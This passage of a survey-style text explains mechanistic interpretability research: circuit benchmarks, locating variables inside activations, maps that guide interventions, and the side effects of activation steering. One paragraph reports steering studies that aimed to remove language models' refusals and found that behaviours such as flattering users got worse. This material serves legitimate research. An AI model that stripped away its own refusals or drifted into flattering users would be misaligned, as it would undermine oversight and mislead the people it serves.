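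Later critics questioned how complete this internal board is. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others argued that the network updates the board with many narrow rules, each for one local pattern, instead of one general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they retrained Othello models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the right next moves. A network might therefore keep only as much of the board as it needs to find legal moves. Experiments that measure only changes in legal moves can't easily distinguish a partial board from a full one.

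For hidden Markov models, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after every token. If the process has three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside the triangle. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such processes and found that a linear map from the residual stream reproduced the pattern.

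One of their processes emits two random bits, followed by a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so knowing the first bit doesn't help predict the second. The network still represented the first bit's value, although the researchers had to combine several layers to recover the full set of beliefs. This suggests that the network carries information about more than the next token.

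Shai and colleagues fitted a map to recorded activations, which doesn't establish that the network uses these beliefs. Similarly, being able to read the quotient from Darade and Thorat's networks didn't establish that those networks used it. Successful steering wouldn't show that Shai and colleagues' network uses the beliefs either, because a direction can steer the output without representing the belief.

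### Scoring circuits in ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a common benchmark that covers four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks include the Alice and Bob sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track scores circuits, and the other scores attempts to find a particular variable inside an activation. Both have public leaderboards with private test data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

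In the circuit track, a method supplies circuits of different sizes, starting with 0.1 per cent of the network's edges. For each one, the benchmark patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything patched. If the margin is 3 in the full network, −3 with everything patched and 1.5 for the circuit, then $f = 4.5/6 = 0.75$. Two scores summarise the results over all sizes, with $k$ as the share of edges kept:

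$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full network. A circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers may favour Bob more strongly than GPT-2 does. If this made $f$ equal 1.4 at every circuit size, CPR would be an excellent 1.4, but CMD would be 0.4.

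Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1 and circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges account for only 1 per cent of that range. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges, and everything from 2 per cent upwards, would have a CMD of only about 0.015, close to the best scores in the benchmark. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find circuits small enough for a person to read.

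Mueller and colleagues also trained one small network with a known circuit for the names task, following the approach of Gupta and colleagues. The table compares the AUROC on that network with the CMD on two pretrained models.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
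| Real patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all the tasks. Methods that score whole components instead of edges did poorly, probably because including a component also includes all its outgoing edges.

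Actually patching every edge didn't always work best, which is surprising because the other methods only estimate its results. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

The two kinds of test also disagree. Real patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the best CMD in the table on GPT-2. Information flow routes matched one of the integrated-gradient methods on the known circuit but did far worse than that method on both pretrained models. Gupta and colleagues describe their networks as a worst-case check, meaning that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on large models. The result for real patching is a reason to doubt this, but it comes from a single network. The random scores also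 had an AUROC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so luck may have noticeably affected the results.

Newer results improved on some of these. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams. Averaging the scores of several existing methods gave a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2, up from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team discarded edges whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. Its method had some of the best CMD scores on the names task but did worse than plain edge attribution on multiple choice with Llama (0.45 against 0.09). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is the clear winner and that the best one depends on the metric.

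### Finding a variable inside an activation

The second track starts with a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might record whether to carry a 1. The experimenter proposes a set of features that hold this variable and replaces their values with the ones they take on "30+47=", where nothing is carried. If the features hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

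Distributed alignment search, the best of the original methods, learns directions in the activation by training on swaps. Mueller and colleagues compared it with sparse autoencoder features and with the activation's ordinary coordinates. For those two, they used training only to select which features or coordinates to swap. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Model | Learned directions | Ordinary coordinates | Autoencoder features |
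|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | Gemma-2 2B | 79 | 56 | 48 |
| Position of the right option | Llama-3.1 8B | 78 | 57 | 56 |
| Carried 1 | Llama-3.1 8B | 52 | 52 | 41 |
| A city's continent | Gemma-2 2B | 75 | 63 | 64 |
| A city's country | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 51 |

The autoencoder features were usually no better than the ordinary coordinates and sometimes clearly worse. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but residual-stream coordinates have no special status, so they should have been easier to outperform than real MLP neurons. In this test the experimenter already knows which variable to look for, so the result doesn't rule out other uses for autoencoders, such as suggesting variables nobody had thought of.

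A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. No method did better than chance at finding the carried 1 in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't detect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows one alternative to carrying, in which the model combines a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit.

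In the 2025 competition, one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search during training. This raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent, and for its language from 63 to 72. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels because of the same worry, and Arad and colleagues ask for similar controls here.

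### When several explanations pass

A harder problem is that even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Makou and colleagues describe work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several circuits, and several interpretations of them, met the usual standards at the same time.

This can happen even in a network with two hidden units. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the network should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It can do this with

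$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

by answering 1 whenever $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above 0.5. The second unit is 1 only if both inputs are. One interpretation of the first unit is that it counts the inputs that are 1. Another is that it only records whether there are any, in which case the network answers 1 if "any" is true and "both" is false.

Both interpretations correctly predict the answer after every possible swap, so they are aliases when only the answer is recorded. For example, inserting $h_1 = 2$ from a run with both inputs on into a run with only one on raises the total from 1 to 2, and the network still answers 1. The first interpretation predicts this answer because the count is high, and the second because "any" is still true. Recording the total before the cutoff distinguishes them, because the second interpretation gives no reason for the total to change.

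Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can carry out the same copying computation, and their smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. This partly answers the concern for real models, because the choice between circuits matters less if they are interchangeable. But the copying tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Circuits that behave alike on every prompt tested may also behave differently on new prompts or after larger interventions.

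Makou and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that faithfulness scores depend on how the experimenter ablates, or removes, the rest of the network, and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. They also cite other researchers who found that GPT-2's names circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs, and that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both necessary and sufficient.

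Mueller and colleagues respond by specifying one second prompt for each example, so that all methods are tested in the same way. This makes the scores comparable, but the chosen test may still be the wrong one. They note that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the circuit has to rank Bob above a random name, which is a different task from ranking Bob above Alice. Methods that found circuits by patching from matched prompts also did better than those that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark tests circuits with the same kind of patching.

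Lin and Liu argued in 2026 that interpretability papers rarely state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a single explanation. For an effect map, these include the basis, the type of change, the readout and the prompts. Erramilli responds to this broader problem by claiming less when less is known about the network. In the Tracr experiment, he could check the map against the program's variables. He had no such reference for Qwen-2.5-7B, so he claims only that the map predicts how the refusal score responds to held-out interventions, not that it has recovered the mechanism behind refusal.

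## Testing whether a map can guide an intervention

A map that predicts held-out changes well on average can still lead to a poor choice of intervention. An average gives every error the same weight, but an intervention moves the activations in only a few directions, and errors in other directions don't affect its outcome.

Suppose an experimenter wants to control the quantity $h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$ and can change only $h_1$ and $h_2$. One map estimates it as $h_1 + 2h_2 + 5h_3$. If $h_3$ is 0 on this prompt, the estimate is right before and after every edit, despite the large error in the coefficient of $h_3$. Another map estimates the quantity as $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$. Its coefficients are closer to the truth overall, but it predicts that raising $h_2$ by 1 will raise the quantity by 1, when the real rise is 2. An experimenter who relied on it would change $h_2$ by twice as much as necessary.

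*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) proves the general rule that a linear estimate stays correct after every allowed edit if and only if it is correct at the starting point and has the right slope along every direction the edits can use. In the example, the first map would fail the starting-point condition if $h_3$ were 1, because its estimate would be 4 too high.

### A precedent from network traffic

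Network engineers had already found that a better estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. Roughan, Thorup and Zhang, in *Traffic Engineering with Estimated Traffic Matrices* (2003), used data from a large Internet provider to simulate a day of traffic. They estimated how much traffic flowed between each pair of places, chose routes to minimize the load on the busiest link, and then tested those routes on the simulated traffic itself.

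They compared three estimates. Simple gravity assumes that the traffic between two places is proportional to the total entering at one and the total leaving at the other. General gravity adds information about how the provider exchanges traffic with other networks. Tomogravity adjusts that estimate to fit the loads measured on links inside the network. The table gives the load on the busiest link, averaged over 24 hours, on a scale where 100 is the load in the worst hour under default routing.

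| Traffic estimate | Average error | Load on busiest link |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gravity | 67% | 57.5 |
| General gravity | 30% | 58.6 |
| Tomogravity | 13% | 47.1 |
| True traffic | 0% | 44.4 |

General gravity had less than half the error of simple gravity but led to slightly worse routes. Although the most accurate of the three estimates gave the best routes, the size of an estimate's error didn't reliably predict the quality of its routes.

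The method of choosing routes mattered too. A more flexible method found the best routes when it had the true traffic, with a load of 42.5. But when it used the tomogravity estimate, its load in one hour was about 400 times the worst load under default routing. It had sent a small flow round a loop, which did no harm according to the estimate but greatly magnified the estimate's error under the real traffic. Roughan and colleagues then penalised loops, which lowered the average load to 53.5, still worse than the simpler method's 47.1.

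### Estimate, decision rule and edit

Erramilli divides an intervention on a neural network into three components: an estimate of some internal quantity, a decision rule that converts the estimate into the size of an edit, and the edit itself, which changes the activations. In control theory these are the observer, the controller and the actuator. For example, a probe might estimate a belief as 2 when the experimenter wants 3, the rule might set the edit to a third of the gap, and the edit would push the activation along a fixed direction. The experimenter can repeat this loop until the gap closes. To test whether a better estimate helps, the experimenter has to keep the rule and the method of editing the same.

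Erramilli compared ten estimates of the target belief in the small transformer trained on two hidden Markov models. They included the exact answer from probability theory, a linear probe, versions with added noise, and one that used only the latest token. Estimates with larger errors led to larger control errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This confirms that estimation errors affected the outcome in this network. But the estimates ranged from exact to deliberately poor, so a strong correlation isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that a small gain in accuracy would help.

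Edits based on the linear probe sometimes controlled the network slightly better than edits based on the exact answer. Erramilli attributes this to the edit acting on what the network actually represents, while the exact answer describes what an ideal observer should believe. If the exact value is 2.0 but the network represents 1.6, bringing the network to 3.0 takes a change of 1.4. An edit based on the exact answer would add only 1.0, while one based on a probe that reads 1.6 would add the full 1.4.

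Erramilli also tested for side effects by replacing the target belief with a mixture of the target and half of the unrelated second belief, and mixing the edit directions in the same proportions. The squared error in the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with the exact, unmixed estimate. But movement of the unrelated belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079. An experimenter who measured only the target would have considered the edit a success. Because both the estimate and the edit changed, we can't tell which caused the extra movement. The mixed edit direction would probably have disturbed the second belief even with a perfect estimate.

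### When the loop settles on the wrong value

*ObserverBench* is a set of tasks that hold the decision rule, the allowed edits and the test cases fixed so that different estimates can compete. Like mechanistic tomography, it is the work of a single author. One part concerns repeated edits along a fixed direction. Let $\hat e_0$ be the initial gap according to the estimate, $e_0$ the real initial gap, and $e_T$ the real gap after $T$ edits. For a linear system,

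$$e_T = e_0 - (1 + \rho)(1 - p^T)\,\hat e_0.$$

Here $p$ is the share of the estimated gap that remains after each edit, and $\rho$ is the proportion by which the target's response to an edit exceeds the estimate's. The amount subtracted from $e_0$ is the total distance the edits move the true value.

Suppose the estimate starts at 0, the target is 1, and each edit closes about 30 per cent of the estimated gap. After 15 edits, the estimated gap is only 0.005. But if the true value starts 0.1 higher than the estimate and responds 20 per cent more strongly to each edit, the true gap starts at 0.9 and ends at $0.9 - 1.2 \times 0.995 = -0.294$. The true value has overshot the target by nearly 0.3, although the estimate is almost exactly on it. More edits would bring the estimate closer to 1 without correcting the overshoot.

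Erramilli tested the formula on small two-block transformers by editing the activations after the first block and letting the second block process them. Although the second block is nonlinear, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.952 with the real final errors and had the right sign in 96 per cent of cases. However, the formula requires the true starting value and the target's real response, which nobody can measure for most concepts in a language model. Erramilli could measure both because he had built the task around a known target.

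In the same experiment, the target depended on two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and in half the models also on their product. Adding the product to both the estimate and the edit direction reduced the total squared error by 29 per cent in the models whose target depended on it, and made no reliable difference in the others. Adding it to only the estimate or only the edit direction made the loop unstable in 10 of 12 models.

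### Predicting an effect and choosing an action

Many interventions consist of one choice, such as which heads to remove. *ObserverBench* tests whether a map can guide such a choice, using the Alice and Bob task in GPT-2 small. The aim is to lower Bob's margin by a chosen amount $t$ on every prompt by removing the same set of heads. *ObserverBench* fits each map to 160 group ablations, then uses it to choose among sets of heads that were not in the fitting data.

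Adding pair terms to the map reduced the error in predicting a set's average effect from 0.486 to 0.395 logits. But the sets chosen with this map missed the desired change by an average of 1.015 logits, compared with 1.016 for sets chosen without pair terms.

The average effect leaves out how much the effect varies between prompts. If $Y_i(m)$ is the fall in the margin on prompt $i$ after removing set $m$, and $\mu(m)$ is its average, the loss is

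$$\mathbb{E}_i|Y_i(m) - t| = |\mu(m) - t| + J_t(m),$$

where $J_t(m)$ is the extra loss from variation. Take $t = 1$. A set that lowers the margin by 1 on every prompt has a loss of 0. Another that lowers it by 2 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest has the same average but a loss of 1, which is as bad as removing nothing. Even perfect knowledge of the averages would have picked the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

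Erramilli therefore fitted a map to the loss, using the same ablations and pair terms. The first trial was flawed because GPT-2 made too many mistakes on the prompts even before any ablation, and because each intervention had to remove at least four heads. Removing the heads chosen with this map gave an average loss of 0.833, well below the 1.076 for the map fitted to average effects but above the 0.750 for removing no heads.

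He then ran a second trial on new prompts, with doing nothing as an option, and a similar trial on Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen task was to continue a repeated pattern, such as giving "blue" after "A red, B blue, C green … B". The available heads were the eight that ablation had shown to matter. The table gives the average loss.

| Basis for the choice | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average effect | 1.093 | 0.955 |
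| Predicted loss | 0.891 | 0.870 |
| Doing nothing | 1.000 | 1.727 |

In GPT-2, the sets selected using the map fitted to the loss had averages further from the target (0.397 instead of 0.286), but their effects varied much less between prompts.

These results are narrower than the table suggests. Erramilli chose $t = 1$ for GPT-2 because the new map had done better at that setting in an earlier pilot. At $t = 0.5$, the new map's choices were 46 per cent worse than doing nothing. The Qwen test included only prompts on which the model already scored the right word higher by a clear margin, and the two maps tied on the largest of its three targets. But the distinction between average effect and loss doesn't depend on these particular models, and an experimenter can measure both from the same ablations.

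### Do directions that read well also steer well?

Independent studies of steering, in which an experimenter adds a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour, point the same way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. A large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference itself. A small one gives more weight to numbers that vary little within each group.

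If $\Delta\mu = (2, 1)$ and the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each group, then $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is (0.5, 4). A probe should therefore rely mostly on the second number because it is less noisy, even though the concept changes the first number more. Pushing along the probe's direction would mainly change the second number, which may have little to do with how the network uses the concept.

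Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would look better only because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness but steered sentiment about as well, so the loss of effect from reusing a probe for steering depends on the concept.

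They also tried to make models answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, using a probe to decide when to steer and the mean difference to do the steering. In Llama, steering every question raised the rate of such answers by 44 percentage points among uncertain mistakes, but also by 7 points among questions the model had answered correctly. Steering only the questions the probe flagged reduced the increase among correctly answered questions to 2 points and kept 65 per cent of the gain among uncertain mistakes. Confident mistakes hardly changed either way.

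The best layer for reading can also differ from the best layer for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the best layer for reading emotions ranged from 29 to 100 per cent of the way through three models, while the best layer for steering ranged from 48 to 74 per cent. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that when a probe's weights were used to steer at one layer, the effect faded within a few layers and behaviour did not change, but steering across a range of layers worked. The fading resembles the self-repair that follows ablation.

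### Side effects in language models

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured what else changes when steering succeeds. The team applied five steering methods to three models, aiming to remove refusals or to reduce hallucinations or bias, and checked the results on 18 datasets. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, worsened most, with scores falling by up to 76 per cent. Steering against hallucinations shifted political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent on average.

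This helps to explain the more favourable result reported in *Angular Steering* (2025), where rotating activations largely preserved scores on general benchmarks, except in one 3-billion-parameter model. These benchmarks mostly test abilities that steering seldom damages, so good scores are weak evidence that other behaviours stayed the same.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. Many side effects changed when the two behaviours were swapped. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the two steering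 directions can't predict this difference, because the result is the same in either order.

Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of editing activations at one layer. They used ordinary text to learn how activations at that layer relate to those a few layers later. From this they estimated how an edit would change the later activations, then applied a probe for each behaviour to the result. Among the strongest predicted effects, they got the direction of change right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Using the real change in activations instead of the estimate improved the forecasts only slightly, so most of the remaining error came from the probes. The AI judge's behaviour scores are also uncertain. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, but human ratings reproduced the AI ordering on only four of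 15 main behaviours.

An experimenter can use a forecast like this to choose which behaviours to check first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the checks. Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the reliability of steering varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer.

### A working order

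Erramilli proposes an order of work for making a map that will guide an intervention. He illustrates its branches on different networks and doesn't compare it with any other order, so the main argument for it is that it avoids unnecessary measurements.

1. **State the use.** Settle the purpose of the map, and the choices that define it, before measuring. *ObserverBench* adds the decision rule, the allowed edits and the loss.
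2. **Start with the cheapest measurement that could be adequate.** If gradients are available, use attribution patching and check it with a few real changes. If they aren't, and only a few parts are likely to matter, change parts in groups.
3. **Let held-out error choose the next measurement.** Depending on the pattern of the errors, add a correction factor, pair terms or a new basis, and stop when the error is small enough for the intended use.
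4. **Test the map through the intended action.** Use new prompts, include doing nothing among the options, and measure the behaviours that should stay the same. In the first GPT-2 test, pair terms would have passed the third step, because they improved the predictions, and failed this one, because they didn't lead to better choices.
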